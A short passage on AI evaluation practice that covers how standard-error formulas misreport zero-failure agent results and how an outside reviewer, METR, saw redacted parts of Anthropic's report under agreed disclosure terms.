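*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when a model fails every run. Three failures in three runs can therefore appear in a table as "0% ± 0%", which looks certain, even though a model that succeeds half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight.

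Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep part of this information private, for example when a prompt makes a model more dangerous, but they can still let outside reviewers see it. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's report for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.
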